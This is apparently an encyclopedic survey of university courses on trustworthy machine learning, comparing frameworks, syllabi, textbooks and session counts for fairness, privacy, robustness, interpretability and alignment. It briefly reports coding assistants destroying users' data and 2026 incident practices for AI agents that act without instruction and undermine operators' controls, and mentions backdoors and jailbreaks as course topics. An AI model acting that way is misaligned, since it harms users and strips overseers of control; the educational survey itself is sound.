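# Trustworthy machine learning courses: teaching fairness, privacy, robustness, interpretability and alignment together

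## What these courses are and where the idea of trustworthy AI came from

Trustworthy machine learning is the study of the properties, other than accuracy, that people want from a computer model trained on data. The usual ones are fairness, privacy, robustness and interpretability, and many courses now add alignment. Many universities teach several of these in one technical course, usually with "trustworthy" or "responsible" in the title. A combined course is one that covers at least three of the five.

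RPI's *CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning, Fall 2025* (2025) describes a seminar that Alex Gittens led at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute for graduate and undergraduate students who already knew the basics of machine learning. Gittens claims that accuracy is no longer enough to judge whether a system deserves trust. The course covers five areas: the alignment of large language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots), attack models, privacy and confidentiality, robustness, and algorithmic fairness. He introduces each area with a few questions, such as how to quantify the risk that a model discloses personal information. After several lectures by Gittens, every student leads at least one session, and the readings are research papers. The seminar component counts for 60 percent of the grade, and a final project and attendance count for 20 percent each.

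A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples, called the training data. The developer holds back other examples, the test data, and measures the model's accuracy on them. A high score shows that the model does well, by one measure, on data resembling the test data.

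Accuracy alone does not settle which model to use. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that for many prediction tasks there is rarely a single best model. Several models reach almost the same accuracy while relying on different features of the data, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Choosing among them requires another criterion, which could be fairness, privacy, robustness, interpretability or alignment.

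### The five properties in plain terms

Fairness concerns unjustified differences in a model's results between individuals or groups. One technical version, group fairness, requires a chosen statistic to be equal across groups. The statistic might be the false positive rate, which is the share of people without some trait whom the model flags as having it. In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), Columbia University computer scientist Jeannette Wing cites Amazon's scrapped recruiting tool, which showed bias against women.

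Privacy concerns the personal information that goes into a model and that an outsider might extract. Deleting names does not protect people, because an attacker can still identify them by matching their remaining attributes against another source of data, as Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*. An attacker can also reconstruct sensitive information from gradients, the numerical corrections computed during training.

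Robustness means that a system still behaves correctly when its inputs are noisy, when someone attacks it, or when the data in use differ from the training data. In one of Wing's examples, graffiti on a stop sign can lead an image classifier to mislabel it. In another, noise in a photograph of a harmless skin lesion can change the output to "malignant".

Interpretability is the study of how a model reaches its outputs, in terms a person can check. Vidal and Ferry give the example of software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, which is opaque and which researchers found no more accurate or fair than people without expertise. They reserve "interpretability" for models whose workings a person can read directly, such as a short decision tree, and use "explainability" for techniques that produce an explanation of a prediction, typically after the fact. The US National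 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses the two terms. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability refers to the mechanisms underlying a system and interpretability to the meaning of its output in context, so a teacher who assigns both texts should point out the difference.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, but no formal definition is generally agreed on. Coding assistants have caused catastrophic losses of data, presumably against their users' wishes. Vidal and Ferry mention these cases as failures of security and reliability, but they could just as easily be taught as failures of alignment. RPI instead defines a system as well aligned when its behaviour follows human norms. Gittens's list of norms includes avoiding biased and privacy-sensitive content, so this kind of alignment covers part of fairness and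 part of privacy. For example, a chatbot that insults an ethnic group could be taught as a failure of either alignment or fairness.

Gittens's five areas do not include interpretability. His students study four of the properties, along with a unit on classifying attackers by their targets, goals and capabilities.

### Separate fields, one borrowed word

Research on these properties developed in different communities, which published in different places. Of the works Wing cites, the paper on differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a model's output) appeared at a cryptography conference in 2006, an early formal treatment of fairness at a theoretical computer science conference in 2012, and the stop-sign attack at a computer vision conference. Fairness researchers also had their own conference, FAT* (fairness, accountability and transparency). DARPA,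 the US defence research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. The US National Science Foundation funded a Center on Trustworthy Machine Learning led by Penn State University, but its main subject was adversarial attacks, so "trustworthy" in its title meant something close to robustness.

The word "trustworthy" came from computer security. The US National Academies published the report *Trust in Cyberspace* in 1999, and the National Science Foundation began a series of research programmes on trust in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo headed "Trustworthy Computing", which referred to an internal paper with four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. The first three were meant to give customers good reason to trust the company's software (Wing, 2020, preprint). Over two decades the idea came to cover six overlapping properties: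 reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability.

Wing's article extends that idea to AI. It keeps the six properties and adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability or explainability, and ethical collection and use of data, and it leaves the list open to others "yet to be identified". A symposium at Columbia in the autumn of 2019 had already brought together researchers from formal methods, security and privacy, fairness, and machine learning.

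Wing also gives a technical reason for treating the properties as one family. Formal verification, which proves programs correct, uses statements of the form M ⊨ P, meaning "the system M satisfies the property P". For example, M might be a program and P the property that no two of its processes ever get stuck waiting for each other. When the system's environment matters, the statement becomes E, M ⊨ P, where E describes that environment. For a learned model, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data, including data that nobody has seen yet, and P can be robustness, privacy or fairness.

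The change is harder than the notation suggests. A traditional proof covers every input, but a learned model is supposed to work only on the sort of data the world produces. The proof therefore has to cover a class of data distributions, which someone has to specify. For example, a hiring tool that is fair to this year's applicants should also be fair to next year's, but only if the two groups are similar, and the proof must define "similar". Wing also sees a circularity, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. One of her suggested solutions is to check those assumptions separately with statistical tools.

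The schema appeals to course designers because it can organise half a syllabus, with a different property P for each topic. Wing concedes that it covers only properties people can formalise, and she doubts that transparency and ethics are among them. Alignment would fit poorly for the same reason, since it has no agreed P.

### Three lists side by side

While Wing was writing for computer scientists, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI was writing for a general audience. Its 52 members came from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and academia. The group circulated its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. Under the final text, summarised on the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements.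 According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, these requirements are based on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

NIST published its list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in January 2023 as part of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. "Valid and reliable" is the base for the others, and "accountable and transparent" relates to all of them.

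The table matches the entries of the three lists by subject. A phrase in quotation marks is the heading in the original.

| Property | European Commission expert group, 2019 | Wing, 2021 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" | "Fairness" | "Fair with harmful bias managed" |
| Privacy | "Privacy and data governance" | "Privacy" | "Privacy-enhanced" |
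| Robustness | "Technical robustness and safety" | "Robustness" | Within "valid and reliable"; attacks under "secure and resilient" |
| Interpretability | Within "transparency" | "Interpretability/Explainability" | "Explainable and interpretable" |
| Transparency | "Transparency" | "Transparency" | "Accountable and transparent" |
| Accountability | "Accountability" | "Accountability" | "Accountable and transparent" |
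| Safety | "Technical robustness and safety" | "Safety" | "Safe" |
| Security | Within "technical robustness and safety" | "Security" | "Secure and resilient" |
| Accuracy | Within "technical robustness and safety" | "Accuracy" | Within "valid and reliable" |
| Human oversight | "Human agency and oversight" | No entry | Within "safe" |
| Alignment | No entry | No entry | No entry |

Fairness, privacy, robustness and some form of explanation appear in all three, which is a decent argument for making them the core of a course. Accountability and transparency also appear in all three, but they are harder to teach in a laboratory because they largely concern organisations, including who answers for a decision, what records exist and how people harmed by it get redress. Documents that share a heading can still disagree about what it covers. The expert group extends its fairness requirement to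 accessibility for people with disabilities. NIST similarly notes that predictions can be balanced across demographic groups while the system remains unusable for some of the people it should serve. Learning only to equalise error rates therefore covers just part of fairness as either document describes it.

None of the lists includes alignment by name, though some include parts of it. The expert group's requirement of human agency and oversight covers keeping a person able to intervene. NIST lists the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function under "safe". Wing explains reliability with the question "Does the system do the right thing?", which comes close to alignment. However, the central problem in alignment is giving a system the right aim in the first place, whereas oversight and shutdown are remedies for a system that has gone wrong.

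The gap is probably not due to ignorance of the subject. One of the 52 European experts was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and two researchers from the centre advised the group. People who compiled such lists also used the term. Slides from IBM Research (2021) list "value alignment" as an attribute of trustworthy AI, alongside explainability and transparency.

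Research surveys have been slow to add alignment. Binkyte and colleagues use five dimensions, but the fifth is accuracy. Vidal and Ferry, writing in July 2026, cover transparency, explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy. A year earlier, Gittens had put alignment first among the areas in his course. This is only one course, but it suggests that teachers added alignment sooner than general surveys did, perhaps because their students use chatbots every day.

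Lists of the properties that make AI trustworthy have grown longer. Rolli (2025), in *Preprint about the trustworthiness landscape in machine learning*, announces a guide for medical and scientific users that explains more than 17 concepts. Wing had already called her own list unwieldy in 2021 and asked researchers to find what its entries have in common. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. A property list, a course plan that gives each property its own unit, is the easiest way to organise a term, but NIST's warning applies to it.

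### From the lists to course titles

The lists reached classrooms by several routes, most directly when Wing taught hers at a summer school in 2025. In her lecture notes, she asks why anyone should trust AI systems that misclassify and hallucinate, then goes through the inherited properties with the same one-line questions as in the article.

The US National Academies held a workshop in 2021 that shows an intermediate step. According to *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), the workshop's themes included turning general ethical principles into specific engineering requirements, with safety, security, interpretability, privacy and fairness as the examples. These examples already resemble a course syllabus. They leave out societal and environmental well-being, one of the seven European requirements, as do Gittens's five areas.

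Course titles vary more than course contents do. "Trustworthy" describes a system that has the desired properties, while "responsible" more naturally describes what people do with a system. Vidal and Ferry use the words this way when they write of the responsible use of machine learning and call the desired models trustworthy. Few authors keep to this distinction. Wing's article is titled *Trustworthy AI* but has a subtitle about "the pursuit of responsible AI", and NIST runs a Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center.

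"Safe" causes more confusion, because it names both one property on a list and an entire field. In NIST's framework, a safe system is one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Researchers in AI safety use the word for a much wider field that includes alignment and the control of very capable systems. The two uses are starting to overlap. In an October 2024 keynote, Wing put the paper "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" beside her own article on the opening slide (Wing, 2024, *Trustworthy AI*). Students comparing courses will learn more from the topics each course lists than from whether it uses the word "safe".

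### Where the documents stand in 2026

In July 2026 the European Commission still posted the 2019 guidelines in their original form, along with the self-assessment checklist that the expert group finished in July 2020 after a pilot phase, so they remain stable course readings.

The American framework is less settled. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page had a notice that the agency was revising version 1.0. A post on a risk-management site, *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), traces the revision to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to remove certain language, and reports that no finished version 1.1 existed in March. The post is a weak source for the cause, but its account of the status matches NIST's notice. NIST has kept adding to the framework, publishing a profile for generative AI in 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile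 in April 2026.

Two developments from the autumn of 2026 affect reading lists. NIST and two US security agencies issued voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices concern alignment, though they don't use the term, and NIST's 2023 list has no entry for it. ExecutiveGov also reports an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST (2026) already uses the new term in a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it released on 9 November with comments open until 18 December. The draft is an obvious reading for a robustness unit, but students who search for "AI" may miss it because its title series and summary refer to "SI systems" throughout.

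## Choosing the subjects and the textbook

After choosing which of the five properties to teach, a course designer has to decide whether and how to connect them. The simplest plan, the property list, doesn't connect them. Other designers organise the term around attacks on models, or around one body of mathematics that students apply to several properties. The choice shapes the reading list and affects which property is left out.

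### One unit per property

Alex Gittens's seminar at RPI, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), follows the simplest plan. According to the syllabus, Gittens gives two lectures on foundations and one introductory lecture on each of five areas. Students teach most of the other sessions from a list of about 40 papers, in 45-minute seminars followed by 20 minutes of discussion.

Separate units are easy to run because a teacher can replace one, move it or hand it to a guest without disturbing the others. Each field also keeps its own definitions and classic papers. But separate units neglect the connections between the fields. Each of Gittens's learning outcomes concerns one property, and none requires a student to analyse two together. The boundaries can also look arbitrary. Gittens puts inference attacks, in which an outsider works out something about the training data or the model, under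 the outcome on noise and attacks, although they threaten privacy.

Gittens's course has two extra learning outcomes for graduate students, on the mathematics of privacy and of robustness to adversarial attacks. Fairness and alignment have no such outcomes, so even a course with equal units can treat some properties more rigorously than others. A sixth unit could add interpretability, which Gittens leaves out.

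### Attacks and threats

Penn State's *IST 597* (2026), a graduate seminar, sorts most of its material by what an attacker wants and when the attacker acts. Attacks on integrity make the model give wrong outputs. The attacker can do this after training by altering the input slightly, or during training by corrupting the examples or planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Attacks on confidentiality extract the training data or copy the model by querying it.

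This plan gives students a repeatable routine of describing the attacker, building the attack, then looking for a defence. Each defence has a concrete attack to stop, which also makes laboratory work easy to design.

Fairness fits badly into a scheme based on attacks because a lender's model, for example, can turn down one group too often when nobody has tampered with it. The Penn State schedule covers fairness, interpretability and uncertainty as separate topics outside its attack scheme. It puts fairness and watermarking (hiding a detectable mark in data or a model) after the attacks on confidentiality and before differential privacy, the best-understood defence, so students learn that defence some time after the attacks it protects against. Alignment has no session of its own, though there is one on the security of language models.

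Eugene Bagdasarian's *Computer Science 684* (2026) at UMass Amherst teaches attacks alongside the guarantees that current research can and cannot offer for generative models. Covering guarantees is useful because students who learn only attacks may conclude that nothing can be proved. The course also includes societal and environmental risks, which raise the same difficulty as fairness because many of them involve no attacker.

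### One body of mathematics

Razaviyayn and Sharan organise their course at the University of Southern California (USC) around optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of some quantity. Ordinary training chooses the model's internal numbers, θ, to minimise a loss L, which measures error on examples. Each example has an input x and a correct answer y. Three of the properties then become changes to the same problem:

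- **Robustness:** minimise over θ the average of max L(θ; x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over every small change δ that an attacker may make to the input. Training prepares the model for the worst case.
- **Fairness:** minimise L(θ) subject to |FPR₁(θ) − FPR₂(θ)| ≤ τ, where FPR₁ and FPR₂ are the false positive rates of two groups and τ is the gap the designer tolerates.
- **Privacy:** keep the original problem but change how the computer solves it, limiting each example's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

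The common form helps students see some trade-offs before they run any code. For example, a fairness requirement may reduce accuracy because adding a constraint can never lower the minimum training loss. However, the schedule follows this idea unevenly. Adversarial training and private training are optimization topics, while the titles of the fairness sessions mostly name definitions and the trade-offs between them. Interpretability has no session. Alignment shares the last session with AI safety, two weeks after students present their projects, although student talks on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions) and safety training cover some of it earlier.

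Information theory offers another shared tool, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. McMaster University's *CAS 751* (2025) opens with f-divergences, which have the form D(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A small divergence is desirable both for privacy, where P and Q can be the distributions of a system's output with and without one person's data, and for fairness, where they can be the distributions of scores a model gives to two groups.

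The course then covers the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same processing to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The same theorem implies both that nobody can weaken a privacy guarantee by further analysing the output alone, and that if two groups have identical score distributions, any decision rule that uses only the score will select them at equal rates.

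This efficiency reduces coverage. McMaster's course description lists interpretability among the objectives that information theory can formulate, but the schedule has no session on interpretability, robustness or alignment. The University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) combines information theory with statistics and learning theory to teach privacy, fairness, watermarking and generalization, which is how well a model performs on data it has not seen. Each course covers only two of the five properties, so neither is a combined course in the sense used here.

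Program verification comes closest to what Jeannette Wing's schema describes, a system that provably satisfies a property. *CS 521* (2022) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign treats a neural network as a program without loops and states robustness as a Hoare triple, {precondition} program {postcondition}. For an image classifier, the precondition might be that no pixel differs from the original photograph by more than ε, and the postcondition that the label stays the same. A verifier passes the whole set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer, enclosing it in a shape that is easy to compute with, such as a box of intervals. Because the box usually contains outputs the network cannot produce, a failed proof does not show that the network is fragile.

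Three years later, Gagandeep Singh's edition of the course, UIUC's *Advanced Topics in Programming Systems* (2025), had added RLHF (training on people's comparisons of outputs), the study of a network's internal mechanisms, and monitoring of a running system. Some additions suit the plan, such as grammar-constrained generation, which enforces an exact property by forcing a language model to produce only text that fits a formal grammar. RLHF fits less well because it supplies no postcondition to prove. Neither edition has a unit on fairness or privacy, but the 2025 lectures on relational verification, which compares a program's behaviour on several inputs, could include the fairness rule that similar people should get similar results.

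*CS 7880* (Ullman, 2025), a doctoral seminar at Northeastern University, has the widest theoretical scope. Its themes are privacy, fairness, generalization, robustness, data deletion and copyright. Learning theory connects some of them directly. For example, if changing one person's record barely changes the result of training, the training method protects that person's privacy and also cannot overfit the sample much. Ullman chooses among the themes according to students' interests and says there is "no set material" to master. That suits doctoral students looking for research problems, but a department could not rely on it to guarantee coverage.

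Mathematical course plans tend to omit the properties that are hardest to define. USC, McMaster, UCSB and Northeastern have no unit on interpretability, and only Illinois covers alignment substantially. A designer who chooses such a plan should decide early whether to teach interpretability and alignment separately or leave them to another course.

### The general textbooks

Three general books have the main title *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, so a reading list should always give the authors. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, wrote the broadest. The publisher Manning listed an early version, *Trust in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2021), but cancelled it, and the finished 256-page book, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2022), came out independently. Varshney's slides, *Trustworthy AI*, explain the book's plan, which is based on four attributes of trustworthy people: competence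 (accuracy), reliability (fairness and robustness), openness (explanation and value alignment) and selflessness (social good).

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Tübingen, is a longer and more technical book. It covers generalization to data unlike the training data, explainability, uncertainty and evaluation, and connects them by moving from "what" a model predicts to "how" it does so. A classifier may recognise cars by their bodies or by the road behind them, and both cues can score well until a car appears somewhere else. In the book's notation, ordinary machine learning deals with the input X and label Y, while the newer kind also deals with Z, the cue the model uses. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that examples of X and Y alone may not determine Z.

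That idea connects robustness to explanation better than a list of topics would, but it doesn't cover fairness or privacy. The authors call both core parts of the subject but leave them out, along with misuse, environmental impact and governance. Leaving out fairness is odd, because the course behind the book is the University of Tübingen's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, and its description lists unfair treatment of demographic groups among the problems that motivate the course.

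*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is a 182-page survey that starts with noisy, unbalanced and adversarial data, continues with privacy and security, and ends with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Pruksachatkun, McAteer and Majumdar, O'Reilly, January 2023) is an option for working engineers.

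The table compares the four by their contents. The entries for Varshney follow Manning's list of topics for the 2021 version.

| Property | Varshney | Mucsányi and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Pruksachatkun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Covered | Omitted | No chapter | Chapter |
| Privacy | Covered, with consent | Omitted | Chapter, with security | Chapter |
| Robustness | Attacks and changing data | Chapter, attacks included | Chapter on data | Chapter |
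| Interpretability | Covered | Chapter | No chapter | Chapter |
| Alignment | Covered | Omitted | No chapter; jailbreaks and hallucination instead | Preface only |

Only Varshney's book covers all five subjects. Its weaknesses for a technical course are its lack of depth and its age. Varshney recommends it to project managers, data scientists and others who "do not shy away from a little math", and builds each chapter around a fictionalised case from practice. Manning's version was last updated in August 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, so a teacher will have to add the methods now used to align language models.

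### What a patchwork costs

The University of Oldenburg in Germany sets no text for its *Trustworthy Machine Learning* module because, according to the module description, "no single textbook" covers all its topics, which include explanation, robustness, uncertainty, fairness and privacy. That claim is too strong if judged by chapter headings, since the O'Reilly book touches on all of these topics, but it is about right for a master's course that expects students to implement the methods.

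Instructors usually combine several single-subject books. Mark Bun does this in Boston University's *CS 391B* (2025), a course for advanced undergraduates on fairness, interpretability, alignment and privacy, with no unit on robustness. He uses Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan on fairness, Christoph Molnar on interpretability, and Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth on differential privacy. All the required reading is free to students, and specialists cover each subject. But the readings don't fit together neatly. For one class on achieving group fairness, Bun assigns five separate page ranges from the same book, and the classes on alignment rely on research papers alone.

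Notation can also conflict between books. Bun's students begin with a chapter of Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's book on learning theory and reach Dwork and Roth in December, and the two books use the same letters for unrelated things. Adding robustness would create more conflicts, as the last column shows. It lists the notation in Aleksander Madry and colleagues' paper on adversarial training, which is on Penn State's reading list.

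| Symbol | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Dwork and Roth | Madry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Error the learner tolerates | Limit on privacy loss | Largest permitted change to an input |
| δ | Chance that the training sample misleads | Small allowance for breaking the ε limit | The change itself |
| S | The training set | A set of possible outputs | The set of permitted changes |

Dwork and Roth also use x and y for two databases that differ by one person, while most machine-learning texts use them for an input and its correct answer. "Small ε" also means different things in different parts of the course. The teacher can easily fix this by choosing one notation for the lectures and handing out a page that translates each book's notation into it.

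Prerequisites are harder to fix because each specialist book assumes its own background, and students in a combined course need all of it. Bun requires probability, algorithms and basic machine learning. Within one month, his students go from Molnar's chapters on linear models to research papers on the inner workings of transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

### Prerequisites on paper and in practice

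Official prerequisites can understate or overstate what students need. Tübingen's module page lists no prerequisites but calls for familiarity with PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), two types of deep network, multivariate calculus, linear algebra, probability, statistics and optimization. The Illinois catalogue entry, UIUC's *CS 521 FML*, requires two upper-level courses, whereas Singh's page asks only for proofs by induction and contradiction and lists computability theory and machine learning as helpful extras. A list of skills would serve students better, preferably with a short diagnostic exercise in the first week.

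A course need not require prior knowledge of machine learning. A draft syllabus from the University of Florida (2025) for a graduate course on security and privacy in machine learning requires only programming fundamentals and lists machine-learning knowledge as "a plus". Attacks probably make this possible, because students can see that a changed image fools a classifier before they understand how the classifier learned. Starting with private training or verification would be much harder.

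The table matches each audience to a plan. The prerequisites come from the named courses and books where these list them, and the book choices are judgements based on the contents above.

| Audience | Prerequisites | Organizing principle | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working professionals, as at UCLA Extension's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* | Practical data-science experience, a little mathematics | One unit per property, taught through cases | Varshney, with Pruksachatkun and colleagues for code |
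| Advanced undergraduates, as at Boston University | Probability, algorithms, basic machine learning | One unit per property | Single-subject books and one notation sheet |
| Mixed undergraduate and graduate seminar, as at RPI | Basic machine learning | One unit per property | Research papers; Varshney for an overview |
| Security students, as at the University of Florida | Programming | Attacks and threats | Research papers; Han and colleagues as a survey |
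| Master's students in machine learning, as at the University of Tübingen | PyTorch, deep learning, calculus, linear algebra, probability | From "what" to "how" | Mucsányi and colleagues, plus separate texts on fairness and privacy |
| Graduate students strong in mathematics, as in the course by Razaviyayn and Sharan | Machine learning, basic optimization, probability, linear algebra | Optimization | Lecture notes and research papers |
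| Theory students, as at McMaster University | Probability, statistics, some machine learning | Information theory | Yury Polyanskiy and Yihong Wu on information theory, with Dwork and Roth |
| Programming-languages students, as at UIUC | Proof by induction and contradiction; computability theory helps | Program verification | Aws Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* |

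## Dividing the weeks and seeing what drops out

After choosing an organizing plan, a course designer has to divide a small number of sessions among the properties. Nine courses with public schedules for 2025 or 2026 each had 6 to 19 sessions on the subjects themselves, not counting introductions, exams and project days. More than a third of those sessions covered robustness and attacks, and fewer than a tenth covered fairness.

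### Nine schedules, counted

Four of the nine courses have already come up: Penn State's *IST 597*, UCLA Extension's online course, Razaviyayn and Sharan's optimization course at USC, and Eugene Bagdasarian's *CS 690* at UMass Amherst (fall 2025). The other five are the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026), ETH Zurich's autumn 2025 course, the University of British Columbia's *EECE 571J* (2025), TU Graz's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Institute of Science Tokyo's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

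A session counts towards a property if its title names the property, or a method or attack that belongs to it. If a title names two properties, the session counts in full for both, which favours subjects that share a day. Robustness includes attacks on a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, as well as changes in the data and proofs that a model withstands small changes to its input. Privacy includes attacks that extract training data or copy a model, and federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. A session counts as alignment only if its title contains that word or names a training method such as RLHF. Introductions, background lectures, optional classes, examinations, project days and guest slots without a stated subject do not count.

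| Course | Sessions counted | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness and attacks | Interpretability | Alignment | None of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State, spring 2026 | 19 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| UMass Amherst, fall 2025 | 18 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| University of Pennsylvania, spring 2026 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| ETH Zurich, autumn 2025 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
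| USC, fall 2025 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TU Graz, summer 2026 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| UCLA Extension, fall 2025 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| UBC, spring 2025 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Institute of Science Tokyo, 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 9 | 26 | 39 | 12 | 6 | 22 |

Robustness is the only property that all nine courses teach. Interpretability and alignment are each missing from four courses, and privacy and fairness are each missing from two. Six of the seven courses that teach fairness give it only one session.

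Only UBC has a session on each of the five properties, and its timetable is also the most even. Explainability, privacy and adversarial attacks each get a three-hour week, alignment shares one with jailbreaking, and fairness shares one with ethics and society. Another week covers privacy and intellectual property law.

Penn's course has the widest gap between its aims and its timetable. The course description includes the question of how to ensure that a system decides fairly and ethically, but no lecture title mentions fairness or privacy. The instructors give four lectures to adversarial robustness, including one on jailbreaking, and two to shifts in the data. Another four cover uncertainty, or how far to trust a model's stated confidence, and four cover explaining why a model made a prediction. Two lectures on training language models from human preferences cover alignment.

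### How far to trust the figures

These schedules are plans, and Penn and Penn State both call theirs tentative. Penn State's lists language-model security, unlearning (removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model) and watermarking without any readings, so some of those sessions may never have taken place.

Titles are also a poor guide to how much time a topic gets. A UBC session lasts three hours and a Penn lecture an hour and a half, so UBC's one week on fairness may cover as much as a full Penn lecture, even though fairness shares that week with other material. The content can also differ from what the title suggests. At UMass, the only reading for the session on fairness and bias is a paper showing that private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others, so students encounter unfairness as a side effect of privacy. UCLA Extension has no week on interpretability,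 but its required software includes SHAP, LIME and Captum, three tools for explaining predictions, which students presumably use in their projects.

This is a convenience sample, because the table includes only courses whose instructors publish a list of sessions by subject. RPI's seminar has no fixed division to count, because students choose most of its papers. Robert Pless's *Trustworthy AI* (2026) relies on guest speakers, whose subjects include product liability, publishing and federal food programmes. The course page for the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes lectures on security, robustness, privacy and safety but gives no weekly plan. Adding that course would probably have lowered fairness's share further. Adding KTH's *DD2570* (2026), whose syllabus takes effect this autumn, would probably have raised that share, since "fairness and diversity" comes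 first in its list of subjects.

A single course can change the smaller totals considerably. USC supplies three of the nine fairness sessions, and without it fairness's share falls from 8 to 6 percent. How sessions are classified also matters. UCLA Extension's week on "Advanced LLM Safety" and a student talk at Graz on reinforcement learning that complies with norms could both count as alignment, which would give alignment eight sessions to fairness's nine. The order of those two is therefore uncertain. Robustness has a secure lead, with 13 more sessions than privacy and more than four times as many as fairness.

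### Six years of one course

A table for one year cannot show whether a missing subject was dropped or never taught. ETH Zurich has kept a web page for each edition of its course since 2020, so changes to the course are easy to follow.

In 2020 the course was called "Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence". ETH Zurich (2020) listed attacks on neural networks, defences, several kinds of certification, interpretability, and probabilistic programming, which means writing statistical models as programs, but not fairness or privacy. By 2021 the course had a new name and had dropped interpretability and probabilistic programming. ETH Zurich (2021) listed one lecture on individual and group fairness and one on attacks against federated learning. ETH Zurich (2022) divided the course into three parts, on robustness, privacy and fairness, and the fairness part was to cover methods with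 guarantees.

The 2023 and 2024 editions gave fairness two lectures and added a fourth part on foundation models, which was meant to revisit all three subjects but got only one lecture at the end of term. The 2025 edition dropped fairness. The opening line of the course description had called for "reliable, secure, robust, and fair" models, but the 2025 version lists reliability, security, privacy and robustness.

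The next table uses the same counting rule for each year that has a full lecture list. The last column overlaps with the others, since a lecture on attacks against language models also counts under robustness.

| Year | Sessions counted | Robustness and attacks | Privacy | Fairness | None of the five | Title mentions language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
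| 2023 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The course stayed the same length from 2024 to 2025, so the instructors removed five sessions to make room for five new ones. They dropped two sessions on fairness, one on regulation and synthetic data, the general lecture on language models, and one on combining logic with deep learning, which they folded into a lecture on certification. They added four sessions on language models, covering attacks, privacy, watermarks and evaluation, and a guest lecture on AI governance by the company LatticeFlow.

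The older core changed little, with adversarial attacks, certification and randomized smoothing (a way to certify a model by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input) appearing in every edition. The 2025 course covers only two of the five properties, robustness and privacy, so it is no longer a combined course by the definition used here. Earlier students studied fairness and interpretability, though never both in the same year.

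### What AI ethics syllabi emphasize

Computing education researchers have also counted syllabi, usually under the heading of AI ethics. For *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) collected 3,395 public syllabi in computer science and related subjects from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions, as of June 2025. Only 75 (2.2 percent) had substantive content on AI ethics. Of these, about 60 percent gave it one session, 20 percent two sessions and 13 percent a week, while 7 percent were entire courses on it.

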